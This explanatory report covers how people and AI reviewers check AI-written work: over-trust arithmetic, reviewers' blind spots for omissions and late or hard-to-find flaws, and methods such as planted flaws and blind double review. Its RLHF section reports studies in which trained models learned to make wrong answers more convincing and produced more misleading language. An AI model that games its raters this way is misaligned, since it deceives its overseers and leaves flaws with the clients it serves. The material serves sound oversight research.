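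People can also become too sure by counting the same evidence twice. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Ozdaglar, 2026) models a worker who combines an AI's recommendation with their own impression and overlooks how much the two have in common. If each is right 80% of the time and they are independent, an answer they agree on is 94% likely to be right. If the worker formed the impression by reading the AI's answer, it is still only 80% likely to be right. In the model, a more capable AI can make a worker who makes this mistake less accurate.

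### The cost of over-trust

Suppose the true error rate is q and the reviewer believes it is m times lower. They check for κ ln m fewer minutes than they should. Undetected flaws shrink by the same proportion in every minute of checking, so stopping that much earlier leaves m times as many, and the escape rate rises from q† to mq†. Each extra escape adds c − R minutes of later work. Since q† = κ/(c − R), the extra escapes add κ(m − 1) minutes per output. Subtracting the checking time saved gives Lijo's formula:

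loss per output = κ(m − 1 − ln m)

With κ = 5 and m = 10, the reviewer saves 11.5 minutes of checking and adds 45 minutes of later work, a net loss of 33.5 minutes. A manager timing the reviews would see about 12 minutes saved per note, because the reviewer also has fewer flaws to repair.

Believing the error rate is too high costs much less. In the table, the true error rate for the short notes is 10%.

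| Believed error rate | Checking time | Notes that go out with a flaw | Minutes lost per note |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8 min | 8.5% | 33.5 |
| 2% | 4.3 min | 4.2% | 12.0 |
| 5% | 8.9 min | 1.7% | 1.5 |
| 10% (correct) | 12.3 min | 0.85% | 0 |
| 20% | 15.8 min | 0.42% | 1.0 |
| 50% | 20.4 min | 0.17% | 4.0 |
| 100% | 23.9 min | 0.08% | 7.0 |

A reviewer who thinks every note has a flaw checks for 11.5 minutes too long. In that extra time, the reviewer catches nine tenths of the flaws that would otherwise have gone out. This saves 4.5 minutes of later work, for a net loss of 7 minutes. Wasted checking grows only with the logarithm of how far the reviewer misjudges the flaw rate, while the damage from over-trust grows almost in proportion to the misjudgment.

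For the same reason, a reviewer who is unsure of the error rate should choose a checking time closer to the one for the higher rate. If the rate is equally likely to be 1% or 10%, the best checking time is 9.4 minutes, which is the time for the average rate of 5.5%. This is longer than 6.6 minutes, the midpoint between the best times for the two rates.

The formula holds only if q is above mq†, which is 8.5% in the ten-fold case. Below that, the over-trusting reviewer doesn't check at all and can't cut review time any further, so the loss is smaller, at 15.6 minutes for a true error rate of 5%. The exact figures also depend on the exponential detection curve, but Lijo proves that on any detection curve an over-trusting reviewer never takes longer than a well-informed one and always lets at least as many flaws through.

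Too little trust in the AI can be very harmful when notes are waiting in a queue. A reviewer who spends 23.9 minutes on each note gets through 20 notes instead of 39 in 480 minutes. If the other 19 go out unread, the harm is far greater than the formula's 7 minutes a note, because the formula counts a wasted minute only as lost time.

### An AI reviewer with the wrong error rate

Lijo tested this prediction in October 2026 with the same AI reviewer and the same kind of briefs as before, each containing nine figures, so a full check was again worthwhile if the error rate was above 4.5%. No people took part. In this part of the experiment, 12 of the 40 briefs contained a planted wrong figure, so the true error rate was 30%.

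When the instructions gave the AI's true error rate, the reviewer looked something up in every brief and let no wrong figure through. When they gave the rate as 3%, the reviewer made an average of 7.2 fewer look-ups per brief and none in 29 of the 40 briefs. It left nine of the 12 flawed briefs uncorrected, or 22.5% of all briefs (95% interval 10% to 35%). Based on the times given in the instructions, trusting the AI too much saved an average of about 21 minutes of checking per brief but added an average of 135 minutes of later work.

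In a third version, Lijo again gave the rate as 3% but told the reviewer to treat claims about the drafter's track record as unverified. The reviewer still made 7.0 fewer look-ups than when given the true rate, and 17.5% of briefs went out with wrong figures. In 26 of the 40 reviews, it described the 3% figure as unverified and then checked nothing. The warning may have failed because the reviewer had no other figure to use. Lijo cites work on AI code reviewers in which removing misleading descriptions of the code, rather than warning about them, restored detection.

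The harm came entirely from the reviewer checking less. In all 20 reviews where it looked up a figure that exposed the error, it corrected the error. The 16 errors it missed were all in reviews where it looked up no such figure.

This was a small test of one model with planted flaws, and the result is less surprising than it sounds. At an error rate of 3%, leaving a brief unchecked loses an expected 18 minutes, while checking it fully takes 27, so the reviewer was right to skip the full check given its instructions. The experiment shows how much damage a false error rate can do when a reviewer acts on it. Human reviewers are seldom given these time estimates, and they may doubt the error rate they are told.

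### People who see a recommendation

*The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest field experiment on how people respond to an AI's recommendations and the reasons it gives. In the experiment, 72 experts and 156 community volunteers screened 48 entries to a global health competition run by MIT Solve, a programme that funds social ventures. Each person passed or rejected entries under two of three conditions, chosen at random: no AI, a recommendation from GPT-4, or the same recommendation with written reasons.

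People who saw no recommendation agreed with GPT-4's verdict 54% of the time. Agreement rose to 73% with a bare recommendation and 75% when the recommendation came with reasons. The reasons had their clearest effect when GPT-4 rejected an entry on a matter of opinion. People agreed with 24% of those rejections without AI, about 44% with a bare recommendation, and about 56% with reasons. When the rejection rested on factual criteria, the reasons made no clear difference, perhaps because people could check a factual claim against the entry.

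The experiment doesn't show that recommendations shorten review. Decision times did not differ between conditions, and the screen had a timer counting down from two and a half minutes. In the sessions where Lane and colleagues recorded mouse clicks, among people who saw reasons, those who clicked more were more likely to overrule a rejection on factual criteria. They may have found grounds for disagreeing by looking further, or they may have looked further because they already disagreed.

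Greater agreement with GPT-4 doesn't necessarily mean worse review, since GPT-4 could have been right. The versions of the study differ on which kind of AI help improved decisions. In the first, people given bare recommendations chose better entries than people given no AI or people also given reasons. A later version, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), reports in its abstract that both AI groups did better than people alone, and that adding reasons did not improve decisions. The newest version, quoted in Wright's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (2026), again finds an improvement only from bare recommendations. In all three versions, written reasons made people follow the AI more but did not help them choose better than a bare recommendation did.

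According to the newest version, the AI's reasons keep people from making "productive overrides" because people rely on the persuasive text instead of verifying for themselves. Wright sums this up as people no longer checking. That is a plausible reading of the overrides, but the equal decision times don't support it. People may have spent the same two minutes reading the AI's reasons instead of the application, which would make the review less thorough without changing its length.

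In other studies, people trusted AI too little. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 41,000 decisions from ten datasets, including skin cancer diagnosis and the detection of faked videos. When the AI disagreed with a person's first judgment and was right, the person switched to its answer only 34% of the time. Ozdaglar estimates that people using AI to answer test questions gave its information about a quarter of the weight it deserved. Even so, the AI raised their accuracy by 21 percentage points, and fully correcting their trust in GPT-4o would have added only about 2.6 more.

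These results may be compatible with over-trust in review. People in the datasets Berger and colleagues used had their own judgment and tended to keep it. Someone who opens an AI-written report usually has no opinion yet about whether the figure on page six is right, so they have less basis for doubting it. People in the X-ray experiments applied slightly higher evidence thresholds to AI advice, but they could also see the image for themselves.

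### Does feeling sure mean being right?

Accumulation models assume that people stop gathering evidence once they are sure enough, and they fit quick decisions well. The evidence for longer reviews is indirect, because the experiments below recorded people's confidence or which answers they accepted, not when they stopped checking.

In the disagreements that Berger and colleagues analysed, people kept their answer in 80% of cases where they were right and the AI was wrong, and in 66% of cases where they were wrong and the AI was right. Treating these figures as a hit rate and a false-alarm rate gives a rough measure of how well people's trust in their own answer tracks its accuracy. The resulting sensitivity (d′) is 0.43, where guessing would give 0, so keeping an answer is only weak evidence that it is right.

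Explanations can make people more confident without making them more accurate. SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) discusses experiments by Ruth Cohen and colleagues in which people caught 16.2% of an AI's mistakes after reading a fluent explanation and 37.5% after seeing only the AI's estimate of how likely it was to be right. The first version of the Cohen paper warned of a "persuasion paradox". A revision in August 2026 dropped the phrase and reported that the differences between the four kinds of support tested fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.055). SmarterArticles concludes that explanations reliably raise confidence, but that their effect on accuracy depends on whether the reader can check them.

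In *Evaluating the False Trust* (2026), people accepted more of an AI's answers when they saw its reasoning or an explanation written afterwards, whether or not the answers were correct. Only seeing arguments both for and against an answer helped them tell whether it was correct. AI judges showed a similar pattern in *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026). Written explanations and supporting data raised their average stated confidence from 3.33 to 3.92 points, while their accuracy rose from 36% to 39%, which could be due to chance.

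A reviewer may also mistake the AI's view for their own. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 specialists in causal analysis study a dataset with an AI agent and recommend a policy. At each of several decisions, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour. On the analytical decisions, the specialists chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Yet more than half of them rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments and only 15% mentioned the agent.

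Neither option in that study was flawed, so following the agent did no measurable harm, and a specialist who hears a good argument may reasonably adopt it. But the result weakens the common safeguard of asking reviewers whether they formed their own view, because many of these specialists could honestly have said yes.

### Learning how often the AI errs

Reviewers estimate an AI's error rate partly from what others tell them and partly from what they see. Trattner summarises two older findings on the difference. Bahner and colleagues found in 2008 that people who had experienced an automated aid's failures checked its advice more than people who had only heard about them. Yin and colleagues found in 2019 that people who are told an accuracy figure revise it based on the accuracy they observe. Telling reviewers that a model errs in 10% of outputs may therefore prompt less checking than a few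 errors they have experienced themselves, and the effect of telling them should fade if they see no errors.

Trattner's theory turns this into a rule. Written in terms of errors, it is

believed error rate = (k × stated rate + errors seen) ÷ (k + outputs seen)

where k is the number of outputs that the statement is worth to this person. The arithmetic is the same as in the earlier example of 50 harmless permission prompts. After 20 correct answers, someone who had heard that an assistant errs 10% of the time would believe the rate is 3.3% if they gave the statement the weight of ten outputs, and 6% if they gave it the weight of 30. With the lower weight, one error among the 20 would have left the figure at 6.7%.

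In Trattner's theory, people are more likely to check when they think the AI makes more mistakes, when checking takes less effort, and when they are more confident in their own ability. They always check if the task can't be done otherwise. The theory has been tested only in simulation. Across 1,000 sets of assumed values, simulated people checked 57% of answers from an assistant that erred at its stated rate, 40% from one that never made the errors they had heard about, and 16% from one they believed was always right. These percentages follow from the assumptions and are not evidence about people. The theory's rule for how people update their beliefs would be wrong if their reliability ratings did not move towards the share of correct answers they saw. Its rule for when people check would be wrong if those who rated the assistant as less reliable did not check more.

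People may also notice an AI's errors without losing much confidence in it. *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) describes a trial in which 48 physicians classified heart sounds with an AI whose reliability fell in steps from 90% to zero. Their accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Only 12.5% volunteered that the AI had got worse, and 37.5% said so when asked directly. Yet because the AI was always wrong in the last stage, their 58% accuracy there means they must have rejected its answers more often than not. They seem to have disagreed with it case by case without concluding that it had become unreliable. It was a laboratory task, 38% of the physicians were still in training, and the sounds and images in the last stage were deliberately mismatched.

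Trattner's theory assumes that an independent explanation shows after every answer whether the assistant was right. Reviewers rarely get one. Suppose they instead count every output in which they found nothing as sound. They then see only the errors they catch, and in the short-note example they catch a share 1 − q†/(believed error rate) of the flaws. Combining the updating rule with Lijo's formula, the believed error rate drifts towards

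q × [1 − q†/(believed error rate)]

If the true error rate is 10% and the reviewer starts with an accurate belief, that belief settles at 9.1%, which does little harm. But if the true rate is less than four times the break-even rate, which for these notes means less than 3.4%, the belief keeps falling. Each reduction in checking hides more errors, which lowers the belief again, until the reviewer stops checking and cannot find out that this was a mistake.

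If 2% of notes are flawed, a reviewer who starts out believing that rate, and gives the belief the weight of 50 notes, would stop checking after about 220 notes, assuming flaws turned up at exactly their average rate. From then on, 2% of notes would go out with a flaw instead of 0.85%. Reviewers could avoid this drift by allowing for the flaws they miss, but they would first have to know how many they miss.

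## Which flaws get through and how training responds

To allow for missed flaws, a reviewer needs to know what kinds they are as well as how many there are. A review removes the flaws that are quick to find, so the remaining flaws are not a representative sample of the original ones.

### Easy flaws and hard ones

In Yang, Wackerly and Rosalsky's 1982 model of proofreading, the reader has the same chance of catching every misprint. Tierney (1983) warned in *The hazards of optimal proofreading* that conclusions from such a model "can be extremely misleading" if some misprints are harder to detect than others.

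Suppose a report contains ten easy flaws, such as typos and mislabelled columns, that take a mean of 2 minutes each to find, and ten hard ones, such as faulty assumptions, that take a mean of 20 minutes each. The reviewer looks for all of them at once, and the chance of finding each one over time follows the exponential detection curve that Lijo uses.

| Minutes of review | Easy flaws left | Hard flaws left | Flaws found so far |
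|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.8 | 7.8 | 11.4 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 6.1 | 13.9 |
| 20 | 0.0 | 3.7 | 16.3 |
| 60 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 19.5 |

After ten minutes, almost no easy flaws remain, but about six hard ones do. The report seems nearly clean because the reviewer found 11.4 flaws in the first five minutes and only 2.5 in the next five. If all the flaws were equally hard to find, that drop would imply a mean search time of 3.3 minutes and only 0.7 flaws left, about a ninth of the true number.

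A reviewer who thinks all flaws are alike stops much too early. If a missed flaw adds 600 minutes of later work and a repair takes 10, as in the short-note example, this reviewer would stop after about 26 minutes, with 2.8 hard flaws remaining. A reviewer who knew about both kinds would continue for 114 minutes and leave almost none. The extra 88 minutes would save about 1,600 minutes of later work.

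A reviewer who keeps counting flaws can discover the mistake in assuming they are all alike. If they were, the reviewer would find on average less than one more flaw between the tenth and twenty-sixth minutes, but the actual average is more than three. A reviewer who stops at ten minutes misses this warning. Finding several easy flaws in a row may also make reviewers more likely to stop early, as it did in experiments by Becker and colleagues.

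### Six kinds of flaw

The models predict that reviewers will miss several kinds of flaw more often than others. Some of these predictions are much better supported than the rest.

| Kind of flaw | Why reviewers should miss it | Tested? |
|---|---|---|
| Slow to find | They stop before they reach it | Yes, on people searching images |
| Late in the output | They have less time and attention left | Yes, on people reviewing code, with a clear result for one flaw of two |
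| Checkable only against an outside source | Reading the output gives no evidence of it | Yes, on AI reviewers |
| Missing content | There is no faulty passage to notice | Yes, with a clear result for AI reviewers and conflicting evidence for people |
| Spread over distant parts | Each part looks sound by itself | In part, on AI reviewers |
| Present alongside a flaw already found | They stop, or look for more of the same | Yes, on people searching images |

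A flaw can belong to several of these groups, and any of them becomes easier to miss when it is rare.

*Satisfaction of search* (Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest figures on slow-to-find flaws. In an experiment designed to resemble the reading of medical images, 60 people looked for faint faces hidden in photographs of forests. When a photograph contained one conspicuous face, they found it 95% of the time, after about three seconds on average. When it contained one well-camouflaged face, they found it 58% of the time, after about eight seconds. They could keep looking within an overall limit that averaged 30 seconds per photograph, but when they missed the camouflaged face, they had typically given up after about 16 seconds.

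Code reviewers also seem to mostly find what is visible in the text. Rahman and colleagues cite research by Siy and colleagues in which 75% of the defects found in review concerned how easy the code was to maintain, not whether it worked. This doesn't show that reviewers missed most of the other defects, because tests may already have removed them.

The best evidence about flaws late in an output comes from a code review experiment by Fregnan and colleagues, in which far fewer participants found one of the two planted flaws when its file came last. Participants' opinions afterwards about whether position had mattered did not match the results, so asking reviewers whether they were as careful at the end as at the start is unlikely to reveal the problem.

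Reading for longer doesn't help a reviewer find flaws that only an outside source can expose. Every sentence the reviewer reads is as likely to appear in a flawed brief as in a sound one, so in Wald's test the likelihood ratio is 1 and the running total doesn't change. The detection curve stays flat until the reviewer opens the filing. Lijo's AI reviewer missed only wrong figures that it had not looked up. People might do worse even with the source open, since they can misread a table or check the wrong year.

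### Missing content

A lawyer can check an invented citation against a legal database, but if a draft leaves out the ruling that decides the case, nothing in the text points to the omission. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) argues that finding such an omission requires redoing the work the AI was supposed to do, so reviewing the output can't be enough "even in principle". That is too strong for some kinds of work, because a reviewer with a list of what a document must contain can check it item by item. For a legal brief, though, making that list may take most of the research.

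AI reviewers can be much better at catching wrong answers than at noticing missing ones. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), a small language model reviewed lists of acceptable answers to vocabulary questions. Each list had two wrong entries added, two right ones removed, or no changes. The model caught 70.6% of the wrong entries but restored only 10.0% of the missing ones. A stronger reviewer with a full set of candidate answers to choose from did better, but the gap remained after allowing for false alarms.

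*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) found the same weakness in a setting closer to professional work. Doctors increasingly use AI to draft notes from recorded consultations, and in three published audits, omissions made up 54% to 86% of the errors in such notes. Fox and colleagues built 500 pairs of notes, identical except for a single error in one, and measured how often an AI judge with access to the transcript scored the flawed note lower. Guessing would give 50%. Across eight designs, the judges did so in 79% to 94% of pairs when the error was an addition or alteration, and in 50% to 63% when it was an omission.

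Rewording the instructions or asking the AI judge several times made little difference. Having it list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note helped, though even this method missed most omissions. One version flagged 24.6% of notes with an omission and 2.7% of complete notes, while another flagged 36.9% and 6.2%. Their sensitivity was almost the same (a d′ of 1.24 and 1.20), so the second version mainly had a lower threshold for flagging. The best ordinary judge flagged 8.3% and 6.5%, a d′ of only 0.13.

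Human reviewers may not share this weakness. Fox and colleagues cite work by Biro and colleagues in which physicians caught planted omissions about as often as objective errors. But *For the record*, a review of research on AI-written clinical notes, concludes from simulation studies that omissions may be especially hard to spot, because the reader has to notice what is missing.

Physicians can catch factual errors and harmful omissions equally often and still miss most of both. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?* summarises an experiment in which Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies. Four of the drafts contained factual errors or harmful omissions, and the physicians missed two thirds of these four on average. According to Medical Economics, all but one of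 the physicians sent at least one flawed reply. If they didn't check the drafts against the patients' records, wrong facts would have been as hard to notice as missing ones, and both would have got through at similar rates. The published rates don't show whether that happened.

### Flaws spread over distant parts

A reviewer can catch a contradiction between two sections only by comparing them. A reviewer who closely reads six of a report's twelve sections, chosen at random, has a 50% chance of reading a section that contains a flaw of its own, but only a 23% chance of reading both sections that contradict each other. Even then, they must remember the first passage when they reach the second. The number of possible comparisons also grows faster than the text. Twelve sections form 66 pairs, and twenty-four form 276.

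In a related case, Fox and colleagues removed an examination finding from the section of a note that should have recorded it, while the doctor's summary still cited it. A reader could have noticed the mismatch by comparing the two sections, but none of the AI methods flagged it. The two best methods generally failed when a missing fact still appeared under another heading, probably because they searched for the fact and found it there. This evidence concerns AI reviewers that check in a particular way, so it only indirectly supports the prediction about people.

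### After the first find

Radiologists have known since the 1960s that after finding one abnormality in an image they are more likely to miss another. They called this "satisfaction of search", on the theory that a reader who has found something feels satisfied and stops looking. Fleck, Samei and Mitroff (2010), in *Generalized "satisfaction of search"*, produced the effect in untrained people searching non-medical images.

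Researchers have disputed for decades whether people miss a second target because they stop searching too soon after finding the first. *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"* (Adamo, Gereke and colleagues, 2021) reviews the evidence. In a 1991 study, radiologists spent as long on chest X-rays with several abnormalities as on those with one. Eye-tracking studies found that people usually kept looking after the first find. Two other explanations fit some of the results better. People may start looking for more of what they have just found, since they miss a second target more often when it is unlike the first. Or the first target may take up attention and memory, since people miss fewer later targets when the first disappears from the screen after they report it.

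Hollingworth and colleagues' forest photographs provide the best recent evidence for early stopping. People found a camouflaged face 58.3% of the time when it appeared alone, but 48.1% of the time when the same face appeared with a conspicuous one. They stopped searching after 16.5 seconds if they had missed a camouflaged face that was alone, and after 12.8 seconds if they had found only the conspicuous face in a photograph with both.

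The shorter search could account for nearly all of the drop. If detection follows an exponential curve, people who find 58.3% of the faces in 16.5 seconds would find about 49% in 12.8 seconds, close to the observed 48.1%. This calculation is rough because the search times come only from photographs in which people missed a face. But people who searched for longer after finding a conspicuous face also found more of the camouflaged ones (a correlation of 0.54), which is consistent with this explanation.

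Hollingworth and colleagues also corrected for a bias in earlier studies. Researchers often count only the images in which people found the conspicuous target first. This excludes images in which the other target was easy enough to find first, so performance seems to drop even if the first find does no harm. With the correction, Hollingworth's team would have expected people to find 55.4% of the camouflaged faces, but people found 46.2%.

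The difference was larger in a further test on 18 radiologists, who found 68.5% of camouflaged faces that appeared alone and 50.0% of those that appeared beside a conspicuous face. They also finished about ten seconds sooner when they had found only the conspicuous face than when they had found nothing. The sample is small, and both groups worked under time pressure, which may make early stopping more common. The effect also depends on what people find. In simulated trauma cases, *Satisfaction of search errors detecting subtle fractures* (2012) reports fewer missed subtle fractures when the other injuries were severe.

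A reviewer who finds a flaw and rejects the draft can sensibly stop there, as long as the next version gets a full review. Stopping is more dangerous when the reviewer corrects the flaw and approves the rest, because finding one flaw may make them feel the job is done when it is a reason to keep looking. Code reviewers may be less prone to this than radiologists, because commenting on one bug can remind them to look for others like it.

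### What training rewards

Missed flaws matter more when a developer trains a model on reviewers' verdicts. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, and the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict their ratings. The developer then trains the first model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. If raters miss a flaw, the output earns as much reward as a sound one.

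The model therefore gains more from avoiding flaws that raters find easily. With three minutes per output, raters would miss 22% of the easy flaws from the earlier example and 86% of the hard ones. Training would quickly remove the easy flaws but do little to reduce the hard ones.

That alone would leave hard flaws about as common as before. They become more common if they come with something raters like. Suppose raters approve a careful, hesitant answer 80% of the time, and approve a more fluent answer with one hard flaw whenever they miss the flaw. With three minutes to check, they approve the flawed answer 86% of the time, so training favours it. With ten minutes, that falls to 61%, and training favours the careful answer. The approval rates are equal at about four and a half minutes.

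### An experiment from 2024

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether RLHF makes a model's errors harder for people to detect. Their models were small and are now very old, so the results are mainly of historical interest, but few experiments have measured how well people review a model's outputs before and after such training.

In one task, a model answered a question about a long passage by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. Thirty-five people, many of them teachers, writers and editors, had three minutes to decide which option was right. In the other task, a model wrote a program, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could run it and write their own tests. Reviewers in both tasks earned more money for correct verdicts.

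Wen and colleagues trained the question-answering model in two ways, once with a general reward model based on people's preferences between chatbot answers and once with a reward model based on people's judgments of arguments about such passages.

| Task | Wrong verdicts before training | Wrong verdicts after | Wrong outputs approved before | Wrong outputs approved after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
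| Questions, task-specific reward model | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The last two columns cover only questions and problems that the model got wrong both before and after training. Training barely made the models more accurate, but people approved their outputs 6 to 14 percentage points more often. With the task-specific reward model, people judged the answers less accurately than chance.

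Raters judging answers used their full three minutes before and after the model was trained, and those judging programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's work (558 seconds on average, up from 540) and wrote slightly more tests. So the extra misses came from errors that were harder to find, not from raters stopping sooner. The wrong answers had become more coherent, and the wrong programs contained fewer of the mistakes that people usually look for.

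If detection follows the exponential curve, the programming results imply that mean search time rose from about 7 minutes to about 13. The raters would have needed about 15 minutes per program to catch as many wrong programs as before. These figures are rough because some approvals were probably guesses.

With a rise like that, a more accurate model could lead a firm to send clients more flawed notes. In the short-note example, suppose training halves the error rate from 10% to 5% but raises the mean search time by 70%, from 5 minutes to 8.5. By Lijo's formula, the best checking time then falls from 12.3 minutes to 10.6, and the share of notes that go out with a flaw rises from 0.85% to 1.4%.

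### What later work disputes and supports

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious problems in the experiment's code when they set out to build on it, as they report in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. During training, the software cut the passages so short that in about 86% to 88% of cases the answering model couldn't have worked out the right answer. The reward model wasn't given the passage, so it could judge only how plausible an argument sounded. The answering model therefore had little chance to earn reward by being right.

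When Chandna and colleagues gave both models the full text and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they used the newer model with the shortened text, accuracy stayed close to guessing but no longer fell as reward rose, so the original decline depended on more than the missing text.

They repeated only one of the three training setups and did not repeat the test on people. In the programming task, the software cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the programs, which may have encouraged dense code that people find hard to read. The original researchers replied that they had limited the information deliberately, because human raters also work with limited information, but the original paper had not mentioned this.

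Given the critique, the question-answering figures are of little use for estimating what ordinary training does. The critique doesn't refute the mechanism, and Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback creates incentives to mislead. The shortened passages even illustrate the danger of flaws that only an outside source can expose, because a grader without the source can't reward correctness and training improves whatever the grader can see. The programming results are less affected, because that training rewarded programs for passing two simple tests, much like the few that raters wrote themselves.

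*Machine Bullshit* (2025) gives partial support from a different experiment. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses received the highest rating, a 48% increase. In a test involving product recommendations, misleading language also became more common, including unverified claims and true statements that left a false impression. Higher ratings therefore did not mean more honest answers. But the experiment didn't measure whether careful reviewers failed to notice the misleading language, so it doesn't replace the disputed measurements of human error.

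The cancer-cell study by Epping and colleagues gives more direct evidence that models inherit reviewers' mistakes. Its image networks missed nearly as many cancerous cells as the labels they learned from. The networks were trained to match those labels rather than to earn approval, so training did not reward them for making errors harder to see.

When AI systems rate outputs, omissions are the flaws most likely to go unpunished. The reviewer in *Judging Is Not Enumerating* caught 70.6% of wrong entries but only 10.0% of missing ones. Suppose a developer trained a model on that reviewer's verdicts, with the same penalty for each error the reviewer caught. Ignoring false alarms, the model would earn the most reward by leaving out any entry it was less than 88% sure of. Its lists would contain few wrong entries but omit many correct ones. Training on the verdicts of people who catch both kinds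 of error equally often would not create this bias, although the model could still learn to make whichever errors those people miss.

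## How to measure the depth of a review and the flaws it misses

Most review software records how often reviewers approve outputs, how many reviews they complete and how long each file stays open. None of these figures measures how much reviewers checked. The approval rate depends on how good the outputs were, and reviewers can complete more reviews by checking less. A file can stay open while the reviewer answers messages, or while they read it without the knowledge to spot a mistake. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), paid reviewers spent a median of 50 minutes on each piece of code, but AI critics caught many more of the deliberately inserted bugs than they did. The reviewers knew Python but sometimes lacked the specialist knowledge the task needed.

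Counting the flaws that reviewers find is not much better. Briand, El Emam and colleagues (1997) point out in *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections* that a low count can mean either a clean document or a poor inspection. If a firm sets a minimum count, inspectors may stop looking once they reach it. To measure depth, the firm needs some outputs whose flaws it already knows.

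### Plant known flaws and time their discovery

The first step is to take outputs that someone has checked thoroughly, insert one flaw in each, and mix them into the reviewers' normal work. The firm records when the reviewer flags each planted flaw or, if they miss it, how long they looked before approving the output. Someone must remove the flaws before anyone uses the outputs.

The planted flaws should be of several kinds. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave them to several AI reviewers. The best caught 71 and the worst 30. Every system missed the same seven errors, all of them omissions, so a test with only wrong statements would have hidden this weakness. The flaws should also range from subtle to blatant, since most of the systems in *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) caught more errors as they became more blatant.

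If detection follows the exponential curve, the mean search time is easy to estimate:

κ ≈ total minutes spent looking ÷ number of planted flaws found

The total must include the time spent on outputs where the reviewer missed the flaw. Suppose reviewers have ten minutes for each of 20 outputs with a planted flaw. They find 12 of the flaws, after four minutes on average, and miss the other eight. They have spent 48 + 80 = 128 minutes looking, so κ is 128/12, or about 10.7 minutes, and 20-minute reviews should find about 85% of such flaws. Averaging only the successful searches would give four minutes, which is far too low. With only 12 finds, the true value of κ could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 19 minutes.

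The firm should make a separate estimate for each kind of flaw and check whether the curve fits. If reviewers find a smaller share of the remaining flaws each minute, either some flaws are harder to find than others or the reviewers are tiring. In Lijo's test of an AI reviewer, the fitted curve had a mean of 3.1 look-ups. The reviewer caught 32%, 48% and 100% of planted errors with one, three and nine look-ups, compared with the curve's predictions of 28%, 62% and 94%. The curve fitted slightly better than a straight line, but each observed rate comes from only 25 drafts. The reviewer caught 89% of the errors that used another company's figure, which left a visible duplicate in the draft, and 44% to 67% of each other kind.

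Planting flaws also makes flaws more common, which can keep reviewers more alert than usual. A firm that wants to measure normal review should therefore plant few of them. At a rate of one per hundred outputs, planting 20 flaws requires 2,000 outputs.

### Why planted flaws can be easier to find

In 1972, Harlan Mills proposed using planted flaws to estimate how many natural ones a program contains. If reviewers find 12 of 20 planted flaws and nine natural ones, the method assumes they also found 60% of the natural flaws, so there were 15 and six remain. But if they actually found only 30% of the natural flaws, there were 30 and 21 remain. Briand and colleagues cite an argument by Musa and colleagues that planted flaws are much easier to find than natural ones, because realistic flaws are hard to invent.

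In *Bigger Isn't Always Better*, Kumar, Bararia and Raj (2026) tested AI code reviewers on planted and real bugs. They scored each model from 0 to 1, combining the share of bugs it found with the share of its complaints that were correct. The best model scored 0.847 on planted bugs and 0.066 on real ones. The planted bugs were familiar mistakes, each alone in a short change (median five lines). The real bugs were in longer changes (median 117 lines), often mixed with unrelated edits.

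The gap is probably smaller than these scores suggest. Kumar and colleagues located the real bugs automatically by assuming that whatever a later fix removed or changed was the bug, and that assumption must sometimes be wrong. The same model scored 0.364 on a separate set of 50 real changes in which people had listed the problems.

A firm can make its test more realistic by using flaws that its own reviewers once missed, in their original documents. Even these may be easier to find than the average missed flaw, because somebody eventually found them.

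### Have a second person check blind

The next step is to have a second person review some of the same outputs without seeing the first reviewer's comments or verdict. Suppose the first finds a flaws, the second finds b, and c of these are the same. *Cardinalities in proofreading* (2025) sets out the mathematician George Pólya's estimate of the total. If there are N flaws and the reviewers find shares p₁ and p₂ of them independently, then a is about p₁N, b is about p₂N, and c is about p₁p₂N. Therefore

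total flaws ≈ ab / c

flaws that neither found ≈ (a − c)(b − c) / c

If one reviewer finds 12 flaws, another finds 10, and 8 are the same, the estimated total is 12 × 10 / 8 = 15. Together they have found 14, so about one remains. Cut the Knot's *Proofreading Example* reports that demographers were using the same estimate by 1949, and that it is undefined when the two reviewers find no flaws in common. Chapman's correction avoids that problem by using (a + 1)(b + 1)/(c + 1) − 1, where a and b are the numbers of flaws each reviewer found and c is the number both found.

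The estimate fails badly when some flaws are harder to find than others. The earlier report has ten easy flaws (a mean search time of 2 minutes) and ten hard ones (20 minutes). If two people review it independently for ten minutes each, the average results are as follows.

| | Easy flaws | Hard flaws | All flaws together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Found by each reviewer | 9.9 | 3.9 | 13.9 |
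| Found by both | 9.9 | 1.5 | 11.4 |
| Pólya's estimate of the total | 10 | 10 | 16.8 |
| Flaws left, according to the estimate | 0.0 | 3.7 | 0.5 |
| Flaws actually left | 0.0 | 3.7 | 3.7 |

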